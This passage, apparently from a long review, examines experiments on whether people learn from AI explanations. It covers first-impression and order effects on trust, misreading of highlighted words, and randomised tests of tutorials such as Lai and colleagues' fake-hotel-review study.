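The incorrect explanations had a clearer effect on how people described the three styles afterwards. A language model scored these descriptions for correctness, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly below people who had seen only answers (62.4%), but not significantly below people who had seen correct explanations (60.0%) or had no AI (57.2%). So people can apparently learn to recognise a building's style from correct labels while picking up some wrong reasons for those labels. This could matter if they later have to justify a decision or classify an unusual building.

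### Help that leaves something to work out

People don't always learn from being given correct answers. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, which people answered first alone, then with some form of help, then alone again. Explanations stated the fact people needed, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and the simulated AI was always right.

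Three experiments, with 221 to 268 people each, tested different forms of AI help. Everyone also answered some questions with no help except feedback afterwards on whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5.

| Form of AI help | Improvement while helped | Learning | Learning without AI |
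|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers at the time, but only people given the explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who answered without AI. A repeat of the experiment with new participants had the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who had to work out the answer from the explanation processed it more deeply. Green arrows on the screen may also have contributed, because they pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal otherwise.

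People learned from answers alone in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment but not from answers with explanations here. A likely reason is that a correct label on a photograph shows people what Art Deco looks like, while a recommendation to choose the meal on the left teaches them very little about avocados, so they have to read the explanation to learn anything.

People can also learn without having to work out the whole answer themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They did five cases alone, 14 in the practice phase and five more alone. One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The one-sided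 explanation listed all the reasons for the AI's choice, pilates. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training, which many people would choose, may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. A second model, trained on laypeople's answers, predicted this mistake.

Adjusted for first-test scores, final scores were 32% for people who had practised without AI, 39% with one-sided explanations and 47% with contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations were significantly better than one-sided ones, which weren't significantly better than no AI. People who saw a randomly chosen alternative instead of a likely mistake scored 41%, but the difference from 47% could be due to chance (*p* = .09). Buçinca and colleagues excluded people with accuracy below 20% only from the groups that had AI help, which probably makes the explanations look somewhat better than they were compared with no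 AI. This doesn't affect the comparison between types of explanation.

People learned more about exercise from contrastive explanations than from one-sided ones, but they were no better at catching the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 practice cases, and over-reliance was 58% with both kinds of explanation. In those four cases, the contrastive explanation compared the AI's wrong answer with an even worse one, which made the wrong answer look good. Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance only while people were still learning. A final set of cases with the AI would have shown whether what people had learned helped them reject bad advice later.

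A much larger experiment found no teaching effect. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to identify three similar species of wild bee, first in ten photographs without help, then in ten with an AI's help, and then in ten more without it. One group saw the AI's answer, and another saw the answer and the AI's confidence in it. Four other groups also saw an explanation, which was either image patches marked as relevant or irrelevant, or three similar photographs. All six groups did better with the AI, but none did noticeably better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten.

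Since everyone had AI help, we can't know how people would have done after practising without it. Chiaburu and colleagues mention tiredness, which may have hidden some learning. But tiredness should have affected all the groups, so the experiment is still good evidence that these explanations taught little beyond what the answers did. The conditions were also poor for learning. The AI was sometimes wrong, people got no feedback to reveal this, and a patch marked as relevant doesn't show a beginner what to notice about it. An explanation like "this species has a fuzzy orange abdomen" might have worked better.

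### When a rising curve shows better use of explanations

People who become more accurate with the AI may have learned to use its explanations, but they may also have learned the task itself or started following the AI more often. Higher accuracy without the AI shows that they have learned the task. To show that people have become better at using explanations, an experimenter has to give two groups equal practice at the task, one with explanations and one without, and then test both groups with explanations and without the AI. The group that practised with explanations should do better when both groups have them, and its lead should be larger than when both work without the AI.

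The first experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to separating learning the model from learning the task. Half the trainees had the AI in the workshop, and half of each group then had it while judging the 30 scans.

| | Judged scans without AI | Judged scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |
| Benefit of AI in the workshop | 3.2 points | 5.8 points |

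The benefit was 2.6 points larger when trainees had the AI on screen. If they had learned only about cancer, and this knowledge helped equally with and without the AI, the two benefits should have been the same. The extra 2.6 points could therefore reflect skill in using the AI, but the difference isn't statistically significant (standard error about 1.7 points). Even if it is real, it applies to the whole display, including the probability, not just the explanatory features.

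The trainees' mistakes are a stronger hint that the workshop taught them about the AI itself. Among those who judged scans with the AI, trainees new to it missed 29% of the cancers, while those who had seen it in the workshop missed 17%. Among those who worked alone, having had the AI in the workshop did not reduce missed cancers (25%, against 21% without it). Knowledge of cancer alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern. Perhaps the workshop taught trainees not to dismiss what they saw on a scan because the AI gave a low probability, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

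There is less evidence that trainees learned to recognise the AI's errors. Those who had seen the AI in the workshop rejected fewer of its correct answers (16% against 23%), but followed its wrong answers about as often (34% against 33%). He and colleagues report that these trainees overrode wrong answers more often under a stricter definition, which counts the AI's answer as "malignant" only if it gives a probability of at least 95%. This definition is misleading because it treats a cancer to which the AI gave a 90% probability as a wrong answer of "benign", so a trainee who followed the AI and answered "malignant" would count as having overridden it. At least eight of the 13 "wrong" answers under this definition were of that kind.

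To learn when an explanation misleads, people probably need to find out when the AI was wrong, and most experiments don't tell them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. When people had explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30 standard deviations, although the range of uncertainty includes no benefit.

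The studies compared here differ in many other ways, and none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. Only ten included feedback on the right answers, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

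## Experiments on first impressions and early misreading

People who find out after every case whether the AI was right can still misjudge it at first. They may have seen too few cases, seen its best or worst work first, or misread its explanations. Seeing more cases solves the first problem, but it doesn't necessarily undo a bias left by the early cases or correct a misreading, such as a wrong idea of what a colour in an explanation means.

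### Too few cases

If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, it has a 33% chance of getting all of the first five cases right (0.8⁵), a 41% chance of getting four right and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. About a quarter of new users would therefore see accuracy of 60% or less, and a third would see no mistakes, even if they all paid perfect attention.

The standard error, the typical gap between the share a user observes and the true share, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*) after *n* cases. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

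| Cases seen | Standard error | Right answers seen by about 95% of users | Chance that a 70% model does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 3 to 5 (60% to 100%) | 50% |
| 20 | 9 points | 13 to 19 (65% to 95%) | 29% |
| 100 | 4 points | 72 to 87 (72% to 87%) | 6% |

The last column is for someone who tries two models on separate sets of cases, one model right 80% of the time and the other 70%. After five cases each, the worse model does at least as well as the better one half the time. After 20 cases each, the amount of practice Baer and colleagues gave their participants, this still happens more than a quarter of the time.

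Users take longer to learn where a model fails than how often it fails, because only the errors are informative. After 20 cases from this model, a user has seen about four errors. To find out whether it does worse on short reviews than on long ones, the user has to divide those four errors between the two groups.

These figures also assume that the user can tell when the model is wrong. Without feedback, people notice only the errors they know enough to spot. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) found that people's first impressions of a system differed with their knowledge of the subject. Real errors also come in clusters. A model that can't recognise pineapples will fail on every pineapple, so a user who sees many of them on the first morning will get a worse impression than the calculation predicts.

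### Meeting strengths or weaknesses first

An order effect occurs when people who see the same cases in different orders reach different judgements. Everyone ends up with the same evidence, so an unlucky sample of cases can't explain the difference.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested for order effects with a tool that searches cooking videos. After exclusions, the study had 110 participants, all students, who checked whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They could use the tool to find all videos showing a particular action, object or place, then watch them. Four rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or confused. Half the students saw the model's strengths first, and the other half saw its weaknesses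 first. Some students in each half were shown explanations, which marked the relevant stretches of video and listed what the model had detected there, along with its confidence.

Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, each accounting for about 6% of the variation between people. The order made no significant difference to how well students judged the model's weak points. Nourani and colleagues suspect this is because some of the model's errors were hard to find. Students had to look through the rejected videos, which usually outnumbered the matches, to discover that a search had missed one.

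Explanations didn't reduce mistakes overall or the effect of order on them. When students had to predict whether the model would match a picture to a search, they were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, compared with 50% for guessing. But the students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led to over-reliance. The results fit that conclusion, and students who saw the system's strengths first also reported using the explanations more. But the experiment didn't measure how often people accepted a wrong search result. The strengths-first group also reached the hardest rules at the end of a task that took about 20 minutes, so tiredness or haste could explain some of their extra mistakes.

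### Repairing a bad first impression

*Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) tested whether trust in an AI recovers over several days. The AI gave advice without explanations. In three sessions, each two days apart, 201 people searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a client's requirements, and they could ask the AI for a suggestion each time. The AI was either right or wrong for a whole session, and the eight groups of 24 to 26 people covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions. People rated their trust at the end of each session.

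Trust recovered in the group whose AI was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, rising significantly after the second session and again after the third. Average trust did not differ significantly among the three groups with two good sessions out of three, regardless of which session was bad.

Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that first impressions matter, mainly because of the groups with only one good session. Average trust was significantly higher when the good session came first than when it came last (*p* = .013). But a good first session can affect all three of the ratings in this average, while a good last session can affect only one. Even a hypothetical user who gave every session equal weight, so that trust always equalled the share of good sessions so far, would have higher average trust when the good session came first.

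| Sessions | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 100% | 50% | 33% | 61% |
| Bad, good, bad | 0% | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Bad, bad, good | 0% | 0% | 33% | 11% |

This user has no bias towards first impressions and ends with the same trust in every row, but the averages differ widely. Their order is the one that Tolmeijer and colleagues take as a sign of a lasting first impression. Comparing only the trust measured after the third session would be a fairer test.

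How people used the advice also suggests that they could revise a bad impression. In the group whose AI was wrong until the last session, about 63% still asked for its advice in that session, and around 70% of them submitted the house it suggested. When the AI was never right, the share who asked fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last. People could check a suggested house against the client's requirements, which probably made it easier to notice that the AI had improved. Across all groups, people who asked for advice submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong.

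### Order effects when users correct the explanations

Some systems ask users to correct a model's explanations and use the corrections to improve the model. If early errors made users too suspicious, or early successes made them too lenient, the model would learn from poor corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested for both effects in two experiments. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box showing where an AI had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The AI was fictitious, so the experimenters controlled every error.

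In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were right. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The boxes that people confirmed or moved covered about 76% of the face on average, and this hardly differed between the groups.

The order in which people saw the AI's errors had a small effect on difficult images with a wrong box. People who saw most of the errors early drew boxes that overlapped the AI's wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups, so they deferred to the AI slightly less. On easy images, the overlap was 13% to 15% in every group. Perfect corrections would have given about 13%, because half the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face. When people could see the face, they put the box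 on it regardless of what they had seen before.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. The AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session. Participants were then told that it had been updated, and everyone had the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. The first session had no significant effect on how far people agreed with the AI in the second or on how much they trusted it, and its effect on the accuracy of their corrections was tiny. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update, but they didn't test this against a group that wasn't told of one.

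Each of these experiments had more than three times as many participants as the kitchen study, enough to detect fairly small effects. The tasks also differed. Nourani and colleagues' students chose which videos to check and could easily leave a mistake undiscovered, whereas Pesenti and colleagues' participants had to respond to every box and could usually see whether it was right. A first impression probably matters most when the user can't or doesn't check the answer. The one clear order effect in the face experiments, on hard images, is consistent with that.

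### Misreading highlighted words

A user who has seen many cases in a fair order can still misread what the screen shows. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest reading of a feature attribution. They showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded red and darker shades marking greater importance. For each sentence, participants rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were assigned at random, so the word itself was no guide to its importance.

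The shade had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But other things affected their answers as well:

- Ratings rose with the length of a word up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones in the same shade.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
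- A word seemed less important when its neighbours were darker.

The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people partly rated how important each word would be to them, which was not the question they were asked. One participant noticed that a full stop was coloured red but gave it 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. This habit could hide the faults that an explanation is supposed to reveal. If a model relies on punctuation, a user who finds that implausible may discount the explanation's evidence.

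Ratings also rose over the session, and in the English study they were still rising after 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues think people rated cautiously at first to leave room for darker shades. In a repeat with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, the rise levelled off about halfway through. The German study confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length, but not the effect of the neighbouring shades.

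A third study had 60 participants and used attributions from a real model. Word length still distorted the ratings when shading showed each word's importance, but not when a bar above the word did. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the shades to cancel the expected errors. This removed the drift over the session but replaced one word-length bias with another. Neither the bars nor the adjusted shades corrected most of the other distortions.

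### Reading more into an explanation than it shows

People can read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people accurate explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other.

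One explanation was a bar chart that ranked seven measurements by their overall importance to the model. Readers could use it to tell whether glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show direction. Another explanation was a coloured map of how one person's result would change if two measurements changed. Many people inferred that these were the two most influential measurements, but Xuan and colleagues had picked them at random from those the model used.

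| Explanation | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% |
| Importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual (a change that would give a low-risk result) | 53% |
| The model itself (its equation or decision tree) | 50% |

People did best with counterfactuals on the statements that the explanation left open, but only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. They did significantly worse with the other three explanations. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what the explanations left out.

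Confidence was misleading here too. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, but they were less confident when the right answer was "cannot infer". Some of the errors may come from the format, since survey participants often assume that a question has an answer and avoid "cannot infer". But that doesn't easily explain why the map and the importance chart, which people understood best, misled them more than counterfactuals did.

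### The illusion of understanding

People tend to think they understand complicated things, such as how a bicycle works, until they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI explanations produce it. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan applications with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Red cells had raised the estimate and blue cells had lowered it. The colours explained individual predictions, but participants had to work out how the model behaved in general.

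Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online alone. They explored the spreadsheet, wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict for new applications, and then saw their results. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each step. The online group also gave a rating before seeing any explanations.

| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Online |
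|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better. On the eight-question test that followed, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group averaged 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than their ratings implied. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the study can't show how much of the learning came from them.

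The moderated group spent almost ten minutes exploring the spreadsheet, while the online group spent under four. Writing an account of the model significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, and answering the questions didn't lower them in either group. The online participants lost confidence only when they saw their scores, which may simply be because they learned they had done badly. The result agrees with Baer and colleagues' finding that many participants said they understood an AI they could barely predict.

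### Skipping explanations that agree

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Three groups also saw an explanation, each in a different format (highlighting, a bar chart or text), and a fourth saw only the suggestion.

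People took about half as long (54%) to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. In 45% of all cases, they spent less than five seconds on the final choice. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and 87% of those who saw the explanation didn't follow the instruction.

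These figures probably overstate how little people read. People who had no explanation to read also made their final decision faster when they agreed with the AI, by a similar proportion, so some of the difference must be time spent deciding whether to change their answer. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. Some people may also have read it and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong. The analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment would need to confirm it, ideally with eye tracking.

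If users read explanations carefully mainly when they disagree with the AI, they learn more slowly. A user who agreed with the AI in 14 of 20 cases may have read only six explanations carefully. The user would also miss cases where both were wrong for the same reason, and where a strange explanation might have been the only warning.

Reading explanations for longer didn't make people much better at judging the AI's answers. They spent the most time on text and bar charts, and changed their minds more often after seeing them. But among people with no experience of AI, text was almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong (73% switched to its answer) as when it was right (77%).

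### What a study of first use can measure

A short study is a good way to catch misreadings. Xuan and colleagues' participants took about 13 minutes on average, which was long enough to show that people infer a direction from a chart that doesn't show one. A designer could add the direction before anyone uses the chart at work. First readings also matter because some explanations are used only once. For example, someone who receives an explanation of a refused loan may never see another.

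Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few cases. If 1,000 people judge the same five outputs, the researcher can measure precisely how people react to those five but learns very little about how they would react to others. Researchers often fix the AI's accuracy in advance, as Pesenti and colleagues did. This controls the number of errors participants see, but the particular errors are still left to chance. Drawing different cases for each participant and showing them in random order would help average out the effects of case selection and any order effects.

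A short study also can't show how users will eventually respond to explanations. Schuff and colleagues would have recorded lower ratings if they had stopped after ten sentences, and Tolmeijer and colleagues would have seen the distrust but not the recovery if they had stopped after one session. To find out whether an explanation method helps regular users, a researcher has to test them again after they have had time to learn.

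Satisfaction surveys measure whether people like an explanation and find it easy. This is useful to know because people may not use a tool they dislike, but it's a poor guide to whether they understand the explanation. Xuan and colleagues' participants rated the importance chart and the two-measurement map as easier to understand than the other explanations, yet these were among the explanations they over-interpreted most. Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. Chromik and colleagues' online participants rated their understanding at 4.75 after seeing the explanations and 3.64 after seeing their test results, in a session that lasted less than half an hour on average.

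## Randomised tests of tutorials and example explanations

Some early misreadings of explanations look easy to prevent by telling people before they start work that a chart of importance doesn't show direction, or by taking them through a few cases with known answers. Very few researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to a tutorial or to no tutorial. The most direct test is still the one that Lai and colleagues ran with fake hotel reviews, which found a small gain.

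### Six rules and ten sample reviews

The task used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers invented the other half. Lai and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the reviews and kept the remaining 320 to test both the model and people. The simple model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, got 86.3% of these right.

One tutorial was a page of six rules, which participants had to keep open for at least 30 seconds. According to the rules, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel ("husband", "business", "vacation"), use stronger emotional language, and contain more verbs, more superlatives and more phrases like "what a lovely day!". Genuine reviews give more concrete detail, especially about space ("small", "bathroom", "location"). The rules came from papers in which similar models were used to study fake reviews. The rules do not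 mention the AI or its colours.

The other tutorials used ten sample reviews. Participants judged each one, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and the coloured words for at least ten seconds. One group also saw the rules briefly before and after the samples.

### Choosing the samples

Lai and colleagues chose the ten samples in three ways. The simplest was to pick them at random. The other two used the model's weights to look for samples that would teach the most important words.

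Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the importance of word *j* in review *i*, counted as zero unless the word is one of the ten coloured words in that review. The overall importance of the word is

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

The square root stops a few very common words from dominating. A word with four times the total importance of another counts only twice as much.

An existing method called SP-LIME looks for the widest coverage of important words. It picks a set *S* of at most ten reviews that maximises

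Σⱼ 1[*W*ᵢⱼ > 0 for some review *i* in *S*] × *I*ⱼ

The term in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each word coloured in at least one sample therefore adds its importance to the total only once. Checking every set of ten would take far too long, so a program adds one review at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible total.

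Lai and colleagues designed the third method around spaced repetition, the finding that people remember material better when they meet it again after a gap. Here the order of the samples matters. If *k* is a sample's place in the sequence, the method maximises

Σⱼ 1[max{*k* : *W*ₖⱼ > 0} − min{*k* : *W*ₖⱼ > 0} ≥ 3] × *I*ⱼ

A word scores only if its first and last appearances are at least three places apart. This invented example shows how the two methods value the same sequence of samples:

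| Word | Importance | Coloured in samples | Score for coverage | Score for spaced repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3 | 2 and 6 | 3 | 3 |
| bathroom | 2 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| husband | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7 | 3 |

The methods rest on different assumptions about memory. With ten samples of ten coloured words each, the coverage method could show 100 different words, while spaced repetition needs to show each word at least twice and so can teach at most 50. The 63% guarantee applies only to coverage, because it depends on each added review contributing less as the set grows. With spaced repetition, a word's first appearance contributes nothing until the word appears again.

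### Results without help on screen

To test the tutorials, Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 480 people to six groups of 80. One group had no training, and each of the others had one type: the rules, random samples, widest-coverage samples, spaced-repetition samples, or the rules with spaced-repetition samples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without coloured words or predictions, and earned $2.50 plus five cents for each correct answer.

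Untrained people judged about 55% of reviews correctly and trained people about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. This improvement closes about a sixth of the accuracy gap between untrained people and the model.

Only the tutorials using rules (*p* = .018) and random samples (*p* = .007) were significantly better than no training. The combination of rules and samples came fairly close to significance (*p* = .10). No tutorial was significantly better than another, so the careful methods of choosing samples had no detectable advantage over picking them at random.

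This is weak evidence that the tutorials were equally good. With 80 people per group and 20 reviews each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Lai and colleagues also had to correct for comparing six groups in pairs, so only gaps of about five points or more could count as significant. The experiment was just large enough to detect the effect of a typical tutorial, and it would probably not have detected the difference if one tutorial had been 50% more effective than the others.

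The success of the rules suggests that people learned about fake reviews rather than about the AI, since someone can apply "genuine reviews describe the bathroom" without knowing that a model exists. The ten samples may also have taught people about fake reviews through their true answers. No group saw the samples with answers but without coloured words, so it is unknown whether the colours contributed to the gain.

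Participants liked the tutorials more than their scores justified. Of the 400 people who had a tutorial, 74% called it useful. The figure was highest, at 90%, for the combination of rules and samples, which had not clearly improved accuracy. Significantly fewer found the random samples useful, although the evidence of a benefit was strongest for that group. A designer who relied on users' opinions to choose between these tutorials would have no reason to pick the random samples.

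### Results with coloured words on screen

If people can't remember what a tutorial taught them, help during the task might let them apply it. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues gave 480 new participants the combined tutorial and then varied what they saw while judging reviews:

- the review alone
- important words in shades of blue, which show importance but not direction
- important words in red and green, which also show direction
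- red and green words with the model's answer
- the same, with a button that opened the rules
- all of this, with a statement that the model is about 86% accurate

Accuracy rose from about 60% with no help to above 70% with red and green words. The blue words made no significant difference (*p* = .67), even though everyone had just studied ten samples in red and green. Adding the model's answer, the rules or the accuracy statement to the red and green words did not significantly improve accuracy further.

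Everyone in this experiment had the tutorial, so the improvement came from the help on screen. Lai and colleagues found that the best scores were similar to those in their earlier work on the same task, in which people saw only minimal examples first. They conclude that the tutorial's main value was to let people do well with coloured words alone, without the model's answer, which leaves more of the judgement to the person. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares separate experiments with different participants.

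They also report that 26 of the 320 people who saw red and green words (8%) beat the model on their 20 reviews, compared with two of the 480 people in the experiment without help. They take this to suggest that people and AI together might outperform AI alone. But luck could explain nearly all of the 8%, because a person who is right 70% of the time will beat a model that is right 86% of the time on about 7% of random sets of 20 reviews, if their mistakes are unrelated. To show that these people were better than the model, Lai and colleagues would have had to test them again on new reviews.

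The remaining experiment comes closest to testing whether a tutorial teaches people to read explanations. Another 480 people judged reviews with coloured words but without the model's answer. Half first studied ten spaced-repetition samples, and the other half went straight to the test. Lai and colleagues also varied the source of the colours. Some participants saw colours based on the simple model's weights, and the rest saw colours based on explanations of BERT, a neural network that was more accurate (90.9%) but much harder to explain.

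There were two kinds of explanation for BERT. One used its attention values, which govern how strongly the network connects words with one another. These values are never negative, so the words could appear only in shades of blue. The other used LIME, which fits a simple model to imitate BERT's answers on close variants of a single review. The simple model's weights were shown in red and green.

Training improved accuracy with all three explanations (*p* < .001 overall). It accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's scores. Given how much scores on 20 reviews vary by chance, that is roughly five or six percentage points of accuracy. The source of the colours accounted for more of the variation (13%). People were most accurate with the simple model's weights, less accurate with LIME and least accurate with attention.

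The tutorial still helped when the explanation was on screen, but this may not be because it taught people to read the explanation. The trained group had also practised on ten reviews and seen the true answers. If the tutorial mainly taught people to use the colours, it should help more when the colours are there, but the estimated gain was five or six points with them and about five without. Each estimate could be off by a few points and the participants were different, so the tutorial may still have helped people a little with reading the colours.

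The simple model's advantage makes sense, because a user who learns that "Chicago" is red can rely on it in the next review, whereas a word's influence on BERT can change with the words around it. Earlier work by the same group had found that the important words vary less in the simple model, which was one reason they expected it to be easier to learn from. Attention may have done poorly less because of BERT than because the highlighting didn't show which label each word supported, since blue words hadn't helped with the simple model either.

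These results don't mean that people should work with a less accurate model. Participants never saw BERT's answers, so its higher accuracy couldn't help them directly. Someone who accepted all of those answers would have been right about 91% of the time, compared with about 70% for trained participants who saw the coloured words.

### Why the gain was so small

Sixteen students thought aloud while using the tutorials, and their comments suggest what went wrong. Of the 12 who studied samples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Another reasoned that nobody would bother to invent a review longer than five lines. All eight who studied the rules remembered and used a couple of them, sometimes citing them by number without being sure the number was right.

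Memorised words are a poor substitute for the model because it weighs every word in a review, while most reviews won't contain many of the few words a person remembers. Knowing why a word is suspicious would also help with words the person hasn't seen marked. For example, someone who knows that fake reviews dwell on the writer's companions can be suspicious of "fiancé" and "in-laws" even if they have only seen "husband" in red. A few students used the samples alone to work out reasons like those in the rules.

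The model's perfect record on the ten samples also hid its mistakes. It had been trained on these reviews, which made it more likely to get them right. On new reviews, a model with 86.3% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 23% of the time. Samples from reviews the model hadn't been trained on would have given users a more accurate picture of its performance.

This flaw can't explain much of the small gain, because most people in the experiments never saw the model's answers and so had nothing to accept or reject. It matters more for people who do see them. Lai and colleagues found that these participants trusted the model's correct answers more than its incorrect ones, but all of them had the tutorial, so the experiments can't show whether it improved or weakened their ability to catch errors.

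Another possibility is that ten samples are too few for such a hard task. Lai and colleagues limited the number to keep the session under 30 minutes. They also wondered whether detecting lies is too difficult to teach in a short tutorial, and whether people would learn more from images, which depend less on culture and experience.

One of their proposals was to let users test their own theories, for instance by removing words from a review and watching the prediction change. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built explanations of this kind for three tasks. Two were predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial, and the third was identifying someone's profession from a short biography. Users could change a defendant's age with a slider, or delete words from a biography,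 and see the model's new prediction. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups.

Interactive explanations didn't reliably make people more accurate than fixed ones. In both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to find the interactive explanations useful, even though these had not improved their decisions. When Liu and colleagues asked which features mattered, people with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race and less likely to name the features with the most weight in the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

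Liu and colleagues suspect that the tool let people confirm what they already believed. Pilot interviews with 15 people point to another problem. Some barely touched the controls, others played with them at length, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". Liu and colleagues responded with an animated video and reminders to use the controls. A tool for testing theories may need its own tutorial to teach people which changes are worth trying and what to conclude from them.

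### Teaching people about their own mistakes

A tutorial can also teach people how good they are at the task. This could improve their use of AI, since people who overrate themselves may reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people who answered difficult logic questions. (This is a different He from the one who led the lung-cancer experiments.) In one question, a physician notes that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in their country than in two comparable ones, and concludes that people there get fewer ulcers. The participant has to pick which of four statements most strengthens the argument.

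Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They did six questions, then four tutorial questions, then another six. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each main set and on two of the four tutorial questions. During the tutorial, half the participants saw the correct answer and, if theirs was different, a handwritten explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. This is a better control than going straight to the last six questions, because both halves had equal practice.

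Half of each group also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, which highlighted the five passages that had received the most attention inside the model. The tutorial didn't teach people to read these highlights, so it could improve their use of the AI only by changing how they saw their own ability, teaching them some logic, or showing them that the AI makes mistakes.

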